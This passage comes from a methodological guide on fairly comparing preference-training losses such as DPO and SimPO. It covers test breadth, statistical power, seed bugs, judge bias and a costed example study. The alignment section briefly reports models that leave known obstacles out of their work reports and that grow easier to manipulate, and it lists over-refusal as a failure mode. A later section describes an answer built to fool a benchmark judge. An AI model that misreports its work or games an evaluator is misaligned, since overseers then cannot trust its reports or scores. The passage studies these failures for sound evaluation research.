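The benefit of the SFT stage also depends on the test. Without that stage, DPO scored higher on GSM8K (36.0 against 30.6), TruthfulQA (51.2 against 44.8) and MMLU (63.1 against 59.9), but its rating on MT-Bench, the conversation test, fell from 6.75 to 4.92 out of 10. Someone who ran only the first three tests would have dropped the SFT stage and ended up with a much worse chatbot.

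Readers should check how an average was calculated. In the original version of the table above, the "Average" column covers only OpenBookQA and BoolQ, which makes DPO and SFT look tied at 67.2. In the table of seven reasoning tests, the printed average for DPO after SFT is 65.64, slightly below the SFT model's 66.09. The seven scores in DPO's row actually average 68.29, which is a gain over SFT and puts DPO second among the five models.

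Every comparison needs a few tests of abilities that the training did not target, with the starting model's scores next to them. The new method doesn't have to win these tests, but readers need to know if it lost 5 points on programming while gaining 2 on chat. Stating in advance how large a loss would count as a failure makes it harder to explain away a large loss later.

### What a claim about alignment has to measure

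Papers on preference training often say that a method improves "alignment" when they have measured only a win rate on a chat test. The word usually means that a model behaves as its developers and users intend, which includes refusing some requests and telling the truth. A paper that uses it in this sense takes on at least six measurements:

| Property | What to measure | Why the other measurements can't replace it |
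|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Win rate or rating on ordinary requests | A model can be harmless because it is useless |
| Harmful compliance | How often the model carries out harmful requests | A model that follows instructions better may follow harmful ones better too |
| Over-refusal | How often the model refuses safe requests, including ones that sound dangerous | Refusing everything gives a perfect score on harmful compliance |
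| Truthfulness | How often the model makes false claims, including claims about its own work | A judge may prefer a confident mistake to an honest "I don't know" |
| Retained capabilities | Mathematics, programming and knowledge, compared with the starting model | Chat tests rarely require these abilities |
| Unfamiliar prompts | The same properties on prompts from other sources | Good behaviour may depend on surface features of the training prompts |

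Harmful compliance and over-refusal are only informative together, because a method can reduce harmful compliance simply by making the model refuse more. In an invented example, a test has 100 harmful requests and 900 safe ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The DPO model carries out 20% of the harmful requests and refuses 5% of the safe ones. A new method lowers the first figure to 8% but raises the second to 30%, so the model gives 12 fewer harmful answers and refuses 225 more safe requests. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad the harmful answers are, but a paper that reported only the first figure would present it as a clear success. The strictest filtering of SafeRLHF by Xu, Fu and colleagues is a real example, as it improved safety but made the model less helpful.

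Unfamiliar prompts are the hardest to cover, because no finite test includes everything that users will ask. According to *How we measure alignment* (December 2026), OpenAI deals with this by using fixed tests for known failures, observing its models in training and in real use, and having AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour. The fixed tests cover five kinds of failure: getting round restrictions, misleading users about obstacles, taking destructive or unauthorised actions, acting on unauthorised requests from other agents, and breaking the company's published rules for model behaviour.

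Most of these failures can occur only when a model uses tools or works on a long task. A typical DPO comparison tests single answers to chat prompts, so it provides no evidence about these failures. A paper that reports such a comparison can avoid the problem by claiming only better chat behaviour.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test measures and found, contrary to its expectations, that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, which matters more for comparing methods. If that holds in general, a test can rank two methods correctly even when neither score accurately estimates everyday behaviour. So far the evidence is one company's account of a single kind of behaviour in its own models.

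OpenAI's releases also show why an overall score isn't enough. The Model Spec Evals check behaviour against the full range of those published rules, and overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The last two scores are close, but they could be just as close if one kind of behaviour had improved a lot and another had become much worse. Something like this happened with GPT-6.2. According to the company's safety report, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, and OpenAI changed when they refuse high-risk requests after finding that they had become easier to manipulate.

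Academic researchers can't observe a model in use by millions of people, but they can copy the other two approaches on a small scale. Adversarial testing needs the same care as tuning, because the result depends on how hard the testers try. If researchers collect prompts that break the DPO model and run them on both models, the new method will look safer even if the two are equally fragile, since nobody has searched for the new model's weak points. A fair test attacks each model separately, with the same number of attempts. It shows how easily someone can make each model fail, but gives little evidence of how often it fails in ordinary use.

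### What a single task can support

None of this makes single-task studies worthless. Many good experiments in this field use one task, and a wider set of tests would have made some of them harder to interpret. The breadth of the tests has to match the breadth of the claim:

| Claim | Tests that could support it |
|---|---|
| The new loss beats DPO on grade-school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model | GSM8K at that size, under both scoring rules |
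| It improves mathematical reasoning | GSM8K, a harder test such as MATH, problems unlike the training data, and at least one larger model |
| It improves chat | Two chat tests on which DPO is far from the maximum, a test of explicit instructions, and checks for losses in mathematics, programming and knowledge |
| It is a better offline method than DPO | Several kinds of training pairs, each with its own tests, on two model families and three sizes |
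| It improves alignment | All six measurements in the previous table |
| A particular cause explains a failure of DPO | One task in which researchers can vary that cause and keep the rest fixed |

The exact numbers of tests and model sizes are a matter of judgement, but each step up in generality adds a new way for the claim to be wrong, and the tests should be able to detect it.

A single task is most useful for testing a mechanism, even if the task has no practical value. In a toy experiment, Geng and colleagues controlled the number of section headings in each training answer and then counted the headings the trained model wrote. This showed clearly that DPO follows the difference between two answers. On a chat benchmark, length, tone and accuracy would have changed together. A single task can also disprove a general claim. Razin and colleagues needed only one prompt and one-word answers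 to show that DPO doesn't always make the preferred answer more likely. Showing how often this happens in practice, and how much it matters, required real preference data.

A paper that claims an improvement in one application can limit its tests to that application. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues developed CPO for translation and tested it on translation, so its poor AlpacaEval 2 score in a later chat comparison doesn't contradict their claim. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose DPO pairs for models that write in a particular user's style. It tests the method on personalised writing and claims an improvement only there, so a low score on MATH wouldn't contradict that claim. Ratings from the users themselves would be a more relevant extra test. The method chooses its training pairs with an external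 quality score, which can be as simple as word overlap with a reference text, and its stated aim is to raise that same score. A model could improve on word overlap without sounding any more like the user.

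## Deciding whether a difference is real: seeds, test questions and judges

Even in a comparison with the right baselines, equal tuning and suitable tests, a new method's two-point lead over DPO could be due to chance. Retraining either model with another random seed would change its score, and so would using a different set of test questions. On a chat test, a different judge might have preferred the other model.

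| Source of error | What chance or bias affects | How to measure it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seed | The order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights | Train each method several times | More training runs |
| Test questions | Which problems happen to be in the test | Standard error across questions | More questions, or a question-by-question comparison |
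| Judge | Which of two answers counts as better | Compare the judge's decisions with people's | A better, unrelated or corrected judge |

Reducing one of these errors does little to reduce the others. Adding a thousand prompts won't remove a judge's bias toward long answers, and adding ten training runs won't make a test set of 1,319 problems represent all of grade-school mathematics.

### The finite set of test questions

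Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, a model that scores 50% has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.7 points either way. HumanEval has only 164 questions, so the standard error at 50% is 3.9 points.

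The simplest way to estimate the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is to add their squared standard errors and take the square root. With both models near 50% on GSM8K, this gives 1.9 points, so a lead must exceed 3.8 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. This method assumes the two scores are independent, but when both models answer the same questions, much of the luck is shared, because an easy set of questions raises both scores.

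A paired comparison removes this shared luck by taking the difference on each question first. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the new method gets right, and $c$ the number that only DPO gets right. The lead is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is approximately $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. Questions that both models solve or both miss drop out. Here are two invented results on GSM8K with the same lead:

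| Only the new method right | Only DPO right | Lead (points) | Paired standard error (points) | Lead ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 80 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 300 | 260 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

A ratio above about 1.96 passes the 5% threshold, so only the first result passes. The unpaired method gives 1.6 in both cases. Readers can't make this calculation from a table of averages, which is a good reason for papers to publish every model's result on every question. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, takes a table of these per-question results as input.

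When a paper gives only averages, the standard error of one model's score can serve as a rough estimate of the paired standard error of a difference. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured paired standard errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two were about the same on many tests, with one answer per question. For two models near 50% on GSM8K, the standard error is 1.4 points, so a lead of about 2.7 points would be significant at the 5% level.

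A difference can pass the threshold by luck in one experiment, but to have an 80% chance of being detected, a real difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 3.9 points in this example. This chance is called power. The number of questions needed to detect a difference $\delta$ with 80% power is about $7.85\,v/\delta^2$, where $v$ is the variance of the question-level differences. With one answer per question and accuracy near 50%, $v$ is near 1/4 by the rule of thumb, so detecting a 3-point difference takes about 2,180 questions, more than GSM8K has.

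Miller gives a more favourable example, in which each question has a fractional score and the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. He calculates that 969 questions are needed to detect a 3-point difference. His formula is right, but the variance in the example should be 1/12, not 1/9, which reduces the number to 727.

Underpowered tests are an old problem in this field. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined claimed improvements on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. On GLUE's three smallest test sets, the average claimed gain was well below the smallest gain those sets could reliably detect.

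Some of the noise comes from sampling the answers, because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. On MATH500, Wang found that this sampling typically contributed more than twice as much standard error as the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces the noise from sampling. On HumanEval, the difference needed for significance was about 11 points unpaired, 8 points paired, and between 2 and 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

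Miller advises against removing sampling noise by making the model always choose its most likely token, unless people will use the model that way. This may take less computation, but it increases the differences between questions. A question that the model gets right 60% of the time may become one that it always gets right, while one that it gets right 40% of the time may become one that it always gets wrong. In Miller's true-or-false example, the variance between questions triples.

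Five models trained with different seeds give 6,595 answers on GSM8K, but to only 1,319 different questions. A formula that treats those answers as independent will produce a standard error that is too small. The same happens when several questions are about one passage. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that grouping the questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

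### Variation between training runs

Retraining a model with the same data and settings but a new seed shows how much the score moves when nothing of interest has changed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) calls this spread the noise floor, and found it roughly twice as large as the error bar that papers usually quote. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), fine-tuning with five seeds gave variances in accuracy as high as 18 on one task, which is a standard deviation of 4.3 points. (Many programmers use 42 as their seed out of habit. It had no advantage.)

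Pairing the runs also helps. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) calculates the gain from SFT to DPO within each of five seeds, then averages the gains. As an invented example, suppose three DPO runs score 48, 50 and 52, and a new method starting from the same three SFT models scores 49.1, 50.9 and 53.0. The averages differ by 1 point and each method's scores have a standard deviation of about 2, so an unpaired test doesn't detect a difference. But the gains within each pair are 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, which is strong evidence of a small improvement. Pairing helps only when the runs share something that affects both scores, such as the SFT checkpoint.

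The symbol ± can mean several things in these tables. A standard deviation describes how much individual runs vary, while the standard error of their average is smaller, by a factor of $\sqrt{5}$ for five runs. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a good example by printing the formula for its standard deviation and stating that the figures are neither confidence intervals nor significance tests.

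By contrast, the main table in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* mixes two formulas for standard deviation. The two 3-billion-parameter DPO runs scored 16.45% and 12.43%, and the table gives their standard deviation as 2.01, calculated by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs before taking the square root. The usual sample formula divides by one less than the number of runs and gives 2.84. The table uses this sample formula for SGRPO's ±0.57.

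### Twenty versions of DPO with five seeds each

The same paper contains the most thorough attempt to test whether new losses beat DPO by more than chance. Xiaoyi Li trained 20 versions, including the original, on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using five seeds for each. These are some of the results, with p-values for the comparison with DPO:

| Loss | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p |
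|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| CPO | 51.43 | 1.57 | +1.67 | 0.219 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.621 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

The p-values come from Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both methods vary equally. For ORPO and DPO, the standard error of the difference is

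$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60^2}{5}+\frac{2.27^2}{5}}=\sqrt{0.072+1.031}\approx 1.05$$

Dividing the lead by this gives $t=4.12/1.05\approx 3.9$. With so few runs, the standard deviations are themselves uncertain, so the test uses a t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom:

$$\frac{(0.072+1.031)^2}{0.072^2/4+1.031^2/4}\approx 4.6$$

A $t$ of 3.9 with 4.6 degrees of freedom corresponds to $p\approx 0.013$. If ORPO and DPO were equally good on average, five runs of each would produce a gap at least this large about 1.3% of the time.

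On its own, that would count as significant. But Li made 19 comparisons with DPO, and if all 19 methods were exactly as good as DPO, about one comparison would still give a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, so each p-value must be below 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. ORPO's p-value is well above that. With the same spread between runs, ORPO would have needed a $t$ of about 6, or a lead of more than 6 points. Only SimPO's difference from DPO meets the corrected threshold, but SimPO scored lower than DPO and ran with the unsuitable β described earlier.

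The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive among all the comparisons, which is a strict standard. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. With that limit set at 10%, the published p-values make ORPO and DPO-Positive significantly better than DPO, and SimPO and AlphaPO (another reference-free loss) significantly worse. At 5%, only SimPO differs significantly from DPO. The finding that no version beats DPO therefore depends partly on the choice of standard, which researchers should make before they see the results.

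All 19 comparisons also use the same five DPO runs. The standard error of DPO's average is about 1 point, so if those runs happened to score low, every other method would look better relative to DPO than it is.

The test also treats the 1,319 questions as fixed. As Wang points out, varying the training seed on one set of questions can't reveal how the scores would change on another set. The two sources of variance add up:

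$$\text{SE}^2\approx\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2}{K}+\frac{\omega^2}{n}$$

Here $K$ is the number of seeds, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations between runs, and $\omega$ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between the two methods' average success rates. Adding seeds shrinks only the first term. If $\omega$ were 0.3, the standard error of ORPO's lead would grow from 1.05 to about 1.3 points.

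### Why no significant winner doesn't mean no difference

A test can miss a real difference because it has too few runs. Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations. The standard calculation for two groups of five gives much lower power:

| Threshold for p | Difference detectable with 80% power | The same in points, at DPO's standard deviation of 2.27 | Power for a difference of 0.8 standard deviations |
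|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.0 standard deviations | 4.6 | 20% |
| 0.0026 | 3.4 standard deviations | 7.7 | about 2% |

So a loss that truly improved accuracy by 4 points would probably have failed the corrected test. Detecting a 1-point improvement with 80% power would take about 80 runs of each method at the ordinary threshold and about 150 at the corrected one.

Confidence intervals show this more directly than p-values. KTO's average was 0.7 points above DPO's, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.5 to +3.9. For ORPO, the interval runs from 1.3 to 6.9, before any correction for the number of comparisons. The experiment rules out a version that beats DPO by 10 points, but it doesn't support the paper's estimate that the choice of loss makes a difference of only about 1 point.

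To claim that two methods are equally good, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, say 1 point, and claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within 1 point of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such bounds beforehand. It also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should show no difference.

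The number of seeds should depend on $\Delta$, the smallest improvement worth having. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate $s$, the standard deviation of the paired difference, and then a power calculation. For 80% power, the number of seeds is about $7.85\,s^2/\Delta^2$. If $s$ is 1.5 points and $\Delta$ is 1 point, that is about 18 seeds. In an example from *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), a test on two reinforcement learning methods found no significant difference with five seeds, but with ten seeds the p-value was 0.0037.

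ORPO and DPO-Positive had the two highest averages in Li's experiment, and that result deserves a follow-up. As originally defined, both methods protect the chosen answer's probability, and the task is mathematics, where displacement does the most harm. But this pattern is visible only after looking at the results, and CPO, whose original loss also has an NLL term, came sixth. ORPO's lead might also come from imitation alone, which the experiment can't rule out because it has no SFT-on-chosen baseline using the same answers. DPO+SFT wasn't among the 20 versions tested. A new experiment with only DPO, DPO+SFT and SFT-on-chosen would need a much weaker correction for multiple comparisons.

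### A bug that made different seeds identical

After running the main experiments, Li discovered that changing the seed had no effect on the offline runs. OXRL is built on the software library PyTorch, whose `DistributedSampler` shuffles the training examples. It uses seed 0 unless another is set, and OXRL's code didn't set one. Every run also started from the same pretrained weights, so the supposedly independent runs were identical. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

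Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods at that size:

| Training | Original score (%) | Scores with three working seeds (%) | New mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90, 55.19, 53.98 | 54.36 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54, 52.16, 52.01 | 52.24 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33, 53.22, 48.90 | 51.15 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58, 49.43, 48.22 | 49.08 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85, 38.06, 41.09 | 38.67 |

The order stayed the same, but the original scores for DPO and SimPO were higher than any of their three new ones. Someone who had trusted the identical runs would have overestimated SimPO's score by almost 5 points and considered the number exact.

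The correction did not extend to the 7-billion-parameter models, where the table still shows a spread of zero for SFT, DPO and SimPO. The ranking that puts SimPO first is therefore based on effectively one run of each method. SimPO leads DPO by 26 questions, or 2.0 points. By the rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the questions alone give a standard error of about 1 point, so the lead is borderline even before allowing for variation between runs.

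In the experiment with 20 versions, the bug also leaves a discrepancy that Li does not explain. For 12 versions, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds, yet accuracy varied between seeds for all 20. The tests used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, so identical models should get almost identical scores. The losses and accuracies may come from different sets of runs. Or training may have been identical and the variation may have arisen during testing, in which case the five "seeds" are repeated measurements of one model and Welch's test doesn't apply to them.

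The p-values for individual versions are therefore provisional until someone checks the raw outputs, which Li has released. SimPO's poor result is more reliable, because the corrected runs reproduced it.

Catching this kind of bug takes a few minutes. Two runs with different seeds should have different losses within the first few training steps. A standard deviation of exactly zero in a results table is also a reason to check the code.

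### When the judge is wrong

On chat tests, the mistakes of a model judge can favour one method systematically.

Suppose two methods are equally good, so each deserves to win half the comparisons, but the new method writes longer answers and the judge favours length. The judge correctly picks the new method in 85% of the comparisons it deserves to win, but correctly picks DPO in only 75% of those DPO deserves to win, giving the new method the other 25%. The new method's measured win rate is then 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 55%. On AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, the standard error is 1.8 points, so this lead looks clearly significant. Adding prompts would shrink the standard error but leave the judge's bias in place, so the false lead would look even more certain.

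AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' best-known bias, a preference for longer answers, by estimating how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. It is more trustworthy than the raw win rate when DPO has made answers longer, but it doesn't correct for headings, bullet points or a confident tone. According to Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, the PPO models from Ivison and colleagues scored highly on the length-controlled measure but were still far too wordy.

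In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed that a program giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt could reach a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2. They designed the answer to deceive the judge model, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce it. Still, a high win rate alone doesn't prove that a model responds to the question, so someone should read a sample of the answers.

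### Judges related to the training data

A subtler bias arises when the judge is related to the model that produced the training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They fine-tuned copies of a smaller model on each set of answers, then used the same three large models to judge the results.

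The leakage score measures how far a trained model's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both teachers, as a percentage of that average. If a model wins 62% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 38% when the rival's teacher does, the average is 50% and the score is (62 − 50)/50, or 24%. For Mistral 7B models trained on GPT-4o's and Gemini's answers, the measured score was 23.6%. Between GPT-4o and Llama it was about zero, so the bias doesn't appear in every pairing.

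Using a different judge from the same family helps only partly. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the two teachers as judges, the score was still 8.9%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are less closely related to the teachers, it was 2.8%.

The bias was much smaller after DPO, at 5.2%. The researchers attribute this to the training method, but the teacher's role also changed. In the SFT experiment the teacher wrote the answers, while in the DPO experiment it only chose between two existing answers, after an SFT stage on human-written data. The lower score may therefore mean that a teacher's choices carry less of its style than its writing does.

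This matters when comparing DPO with DPO+SFT. If a model related to the judge wrote the chosen answers, a supervised term that imitates them may pick up more of the style that the judge scores highly, and DPO+SFT could then win on style alone. The size of this effect is unknown because the leakage experiments didn't include a combined loss, but an unrelated second judge would show whether the ranking depends on it.

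Style seems to be a large part of the problem. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic features while keeping the content, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably identify which answers came from their own students, so asking a judge to identify them does not guard against the bias. Describing the bias in the judge's prompt didn't help either. On a set of human-labelled comparisons, a measure of bias in the judge's mistakes was 17.8 without the description and 18.3 with it. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate calibration set reduced the measure to 7.3.

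Researchers can make a similar correction with human labels from their own comparison. Let $q$ be the new method's measured win rate, $a$ the share of its deserved wins that the judge recognises, and $d$ the same share for DPO. The corrected win rate is

$$\frac{q-(1-d)}{a+d-1}$$

In the earlier example this is (0.55 − 0.25)/0.60 = 50%, the true value. The correction adds uncertainty because $a$ and $d$ are estimates. With 100 human-labelled wins for each method, $a$ and $d$ each have a standard error of about 4 points, so the corrected result can't show whether a lead of 2 or 3 points is real, but it can show whether a lead of 15 points is mostly due to the judge's bias.

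People should label a random sample of the comparisons without knowing which method produced which answer or what the judge decided. The judge should see each pair in both orders, because Zheng and colleagues also found that a GPT-4 judge tended to prefer whichever answer came first. If two unrelated judges and the human labels all favour the same method, judge bias is unlikely to explain its lead. If the judges disagree, it is better to report both results than to average them, because an average of two biased win rates has no clear meaning.

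## A comparison planned, costed and reported

Suppose a research group wants to publish the claim that its new loss "aligns 7–8B models better than DPO". The loss, SimPO+SFT, takes SimPO's preference term, which needs no reference model, and adds an averaged NLL term on the chosen answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta\,\ell_w}{n_w}-\frac{\beta\,\ell_l}{n_l}-\gamma\Big)-\frac{\alpha}{n_w}\,\ell_w$$

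The group and its results are fictional, but the run times and prices below come from published work.

### Writing the claim

The draft claim is too vague to test. "Aligns" would commit the group to measuring safety and truthfulness, which it doesn't plan to do. "DPO" could mean DPO with or without an NLL term, and "7–8B models" covers dozens of models and any training data. A version that the group can test is longer:

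> Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, trained offline on the same UltraFeedback pairs, score higher on two chat tests with SimPO+SFT than with equally tuned DPO, DPO+SFT, SimPO or SFT-on-chosen. With SimPO+SFT, they score no more than 3 points lower than with DPO+SFT in mathematics, programming, knowledge or following explicit instructions.

### The run matrix and its cost

The four preference methods are DPO and SimPO, each with and without the supervised term, in a two-by-two design. Comparing SimPO+SFT with SimPO isolates the effect of the supervised term, and comparing SimPO+SFT with DPO+SFT tests SimPO's preference term. Neither comparison can show that removing the reference model helps, because SimPO also averages log-probabilities over tokens and adds a margin.

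Every run starts from one of two public SFT models, a Mistral 7B and a Llama 3 8B, both fine-tuned on UltraChat. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) used the same pair. For each model family, every method gets one run at each of twelve settings, then five more runs at its best setting. These final runs use new seeds because part of the winning search run's score was probably luck. Repeating every setting five times would take 600 runs instead of 170.

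Each family needs its own hyperparameter search. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) ran DPO over a grid of learning rates and β on Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The best settings for one model size or dataset did not reliably suit another. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting scored about 295 Elo points above the worst, so it would win 84.5% of direct comparisons with it. DPO's improvement over the SFT model was only 176 points, and the worst settings made the model worse than the SFT model.

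The group might base its first cost estimate on *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, which averaged about one H100 GPU-hour per run, at roughly $3 an hour. At that average, 170 runs would take one GPU a week. But most of the study's runs trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for less than half an hour. A DPO run at 7 billion parameters took about 6 hours, even with LoRA and only about 9,600 short pairs (if every step used a full batch of eight). At the same speed, UltraFeedback's 61,135 pairs would take about 38 hours.

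The training runs in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) are a closer match, because they used 7–8B models and UltraFeedback, on four A800 GPUs. DPO took almost 8 hours and SimPO took 6.17, or about 32 and 25 GPU-hours. SimPO therefore took about 0.77 times as long as DPO, close to the 0.75 predicted by counting forward and backward passes. By the same count, one epoch of SFT-on-chosen would take about 12 GPU-hours.

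The run counts below cover both families:

| Method | What the search varies | Search runs | Final runs | GPU-hours per run | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT-on-chosen | Learning rate, one or two epochs | 24 | 10 | 18 on average | 612 |
| DPO | Learning rate, β | 24 | 10 | 32 | 1,088 |
| DPO+SFT | Learning rate, β, α | 24 | 10 | 32 | 1,088 |
| SimPO | Learning rate, β, γ | 24 | 10 | 25 | 850 |
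| SimPO+SFT | Learning rate, β, γ, α | 24 | 10 | 25 | 850 |
| All | | 120 | 50 | | 4,488 |

Allowing 2 GPU-hours to evaluate each run adds 340 hours, and a reserve of 15% for crashes brings the total to about 5,550 GPU-hours, or roughly $16,700 at $3 an hour. The estimate of one hour per run was too low by a factor of more than 30. The full plan is still modest for this field, where Mahadik and colleagues used about 11,849 H100-hours to study DPO alone.

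Model judges are a separate cost. The 50 final models each answer 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts and 500 Arena-Hard prompts, which makes 65,250 comparisons in total, or 130,500 if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

### The decision rule

The group writes down its rule, with a date, before training anything.

The main measure is the mean of the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores, averaged over both families. The rule also specifies the judge model and its version. *LSC-DPO* (2026) shows why specifying the judge matters. It re-evaluated the Llama 3 8B checkpoints released with the SimPO study on Arena-Hard, using currently available judges. Every preference-trained model it evaluated scored below the SFT model, although the same checkpoints had done well on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench.

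**Choosing settings.** A separate judge model scores answers to held-out UltraFeedback prompts, and each method keeps the setting with the highest score. Validation loss would take less compute but is a poor guide. Mahadik and colleagues measured how far the settings chosen by validation loss fell short of the best, on a scale where 0 is the best setting in the grid and 1 the worst. On chat tests, the average was 0.62, and for the smallest model the setting with the lowest loss was the worst in the grid.

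The chosen setting then applies to every test. Models with 4 billion parameters scored best on the chat tests at a learning rate of $4\times10^{-7}$, and on tests with fixed right answers at a rate five times higher. If the group could switch settings between tests, its table might combine the chat score of one model with the mathematics score of another.

To win, SimPO+SFT must lead each of the four trained baselines by at least 2 points on the main measure, with a 95% interval that excludes zero, and it must lead in both families. Because the claim requires all four comparisons to succeed, the group can test each at the 5% level without a Bonferroni correction. The group would need the correction if one success were enough.

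With the standard deviations assumed in the earlier examples (1.5 points between paired runs and 0.3 between questions), the standard error of a lead is about 1 point. A true lead of 3 points over one baseline would pass about 85% of the time, but one of 2 points would pass only about half the time.

The other tests are IFEval for explicit instructions, GSM8K for mathematics, HumanEval for programming and MMLU for knowledge. On each, the group compares SimPO+SFT with DPO+SFT. The result is a loss if SimPO+SFT scores more than 3 points lower and the interval for the difference excludes zero. It is a tie if the whole interval lies within 3 points of zero, and unresolved otherwise. A single loss is enough to reject the claim.

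### The same question with a tenth of the compute

A group with 555 GPU-hours has to narrow its comparison. It could train all five methods once on both families at default settings in about 250 hours, but without tuning or a measure of variation between runs, the results would provide little evidence about which loss is better.

This plan keeps only Mistral 7B and fully compares only DPO+SFT and SimPO+SFT, because a smaller comparison done properly is more useful than a larger, flawed one. Each search includes settings with α = 0, so the group also gets a rough look at plain DPO and SimPO.

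Shorter search runs save the most. Mahadik and colleagues found that checkpoints 20–30% of the way through training already helped predict which settings would finish well. The group can therefore try eight settings per method, stop each run after a quarter of its steps, and complete only the best two. Because those checkpoints came from full-length runs, the learning-rate schedule should still be set for the full length. Four runs with new seeds for each winner, plus evaluation and a reserve, bring the total to about 555 hours.

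Tuning on a tiny model would take even less compute, but the best settings may not carry over and the scores may be unreliable. Two judges' rankings of nine DPO settings were nearly unrelated for the 0.6-billion-parameter model (correlation −0.27), but correlated at 0.90 or higher at the four larger sizes.

| | Full plan | Reduced plan | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model families | 2 | 1 | It names Mistral 7B, not "7–8B models" |
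| Methods with final runs | 5 | 2 | It mentions only DPO+SFT and can't credit the supervised term |
| Search per method and family | 12 full runs | 8 quarter-length runs, 2 of them completed | It describes the tuning as limited |
| Final seeds per family | 5 | 4 | The smallest lead with 80% power rises from about 2.7 to 3.5 points |

Evaluation takes little compute, so the plan keeps all five task groups. If the result is favourable, the paper can report that SimPO+SFT beat DPO+SFT at chat on Mistral 7B with UltraFeedback. This claim is much narrower than the original, but another group could build on it.

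### Results, and the sentence they support

Suppose the full plan produces these invented scores, averaged over seeds and families:

| Task group | Start | SFT-on-chosen | DPO | DPO+SFT | SimPO | SimPO+SFT | Lead over DPO+SFT (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 8.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 | 20.4 | 20.9 | 23.6 | +3.2 (1.3 to 5.1) | Win |
| Instructions | 40.0 | 41.0 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 45.9 | +0.3 (−2.3 to 2.9) | Tie |
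| Knowledge | 61.0 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 61.1 | 60.9 | 61.0 | −0.1 (−0.7 to 0.5) | Tie |
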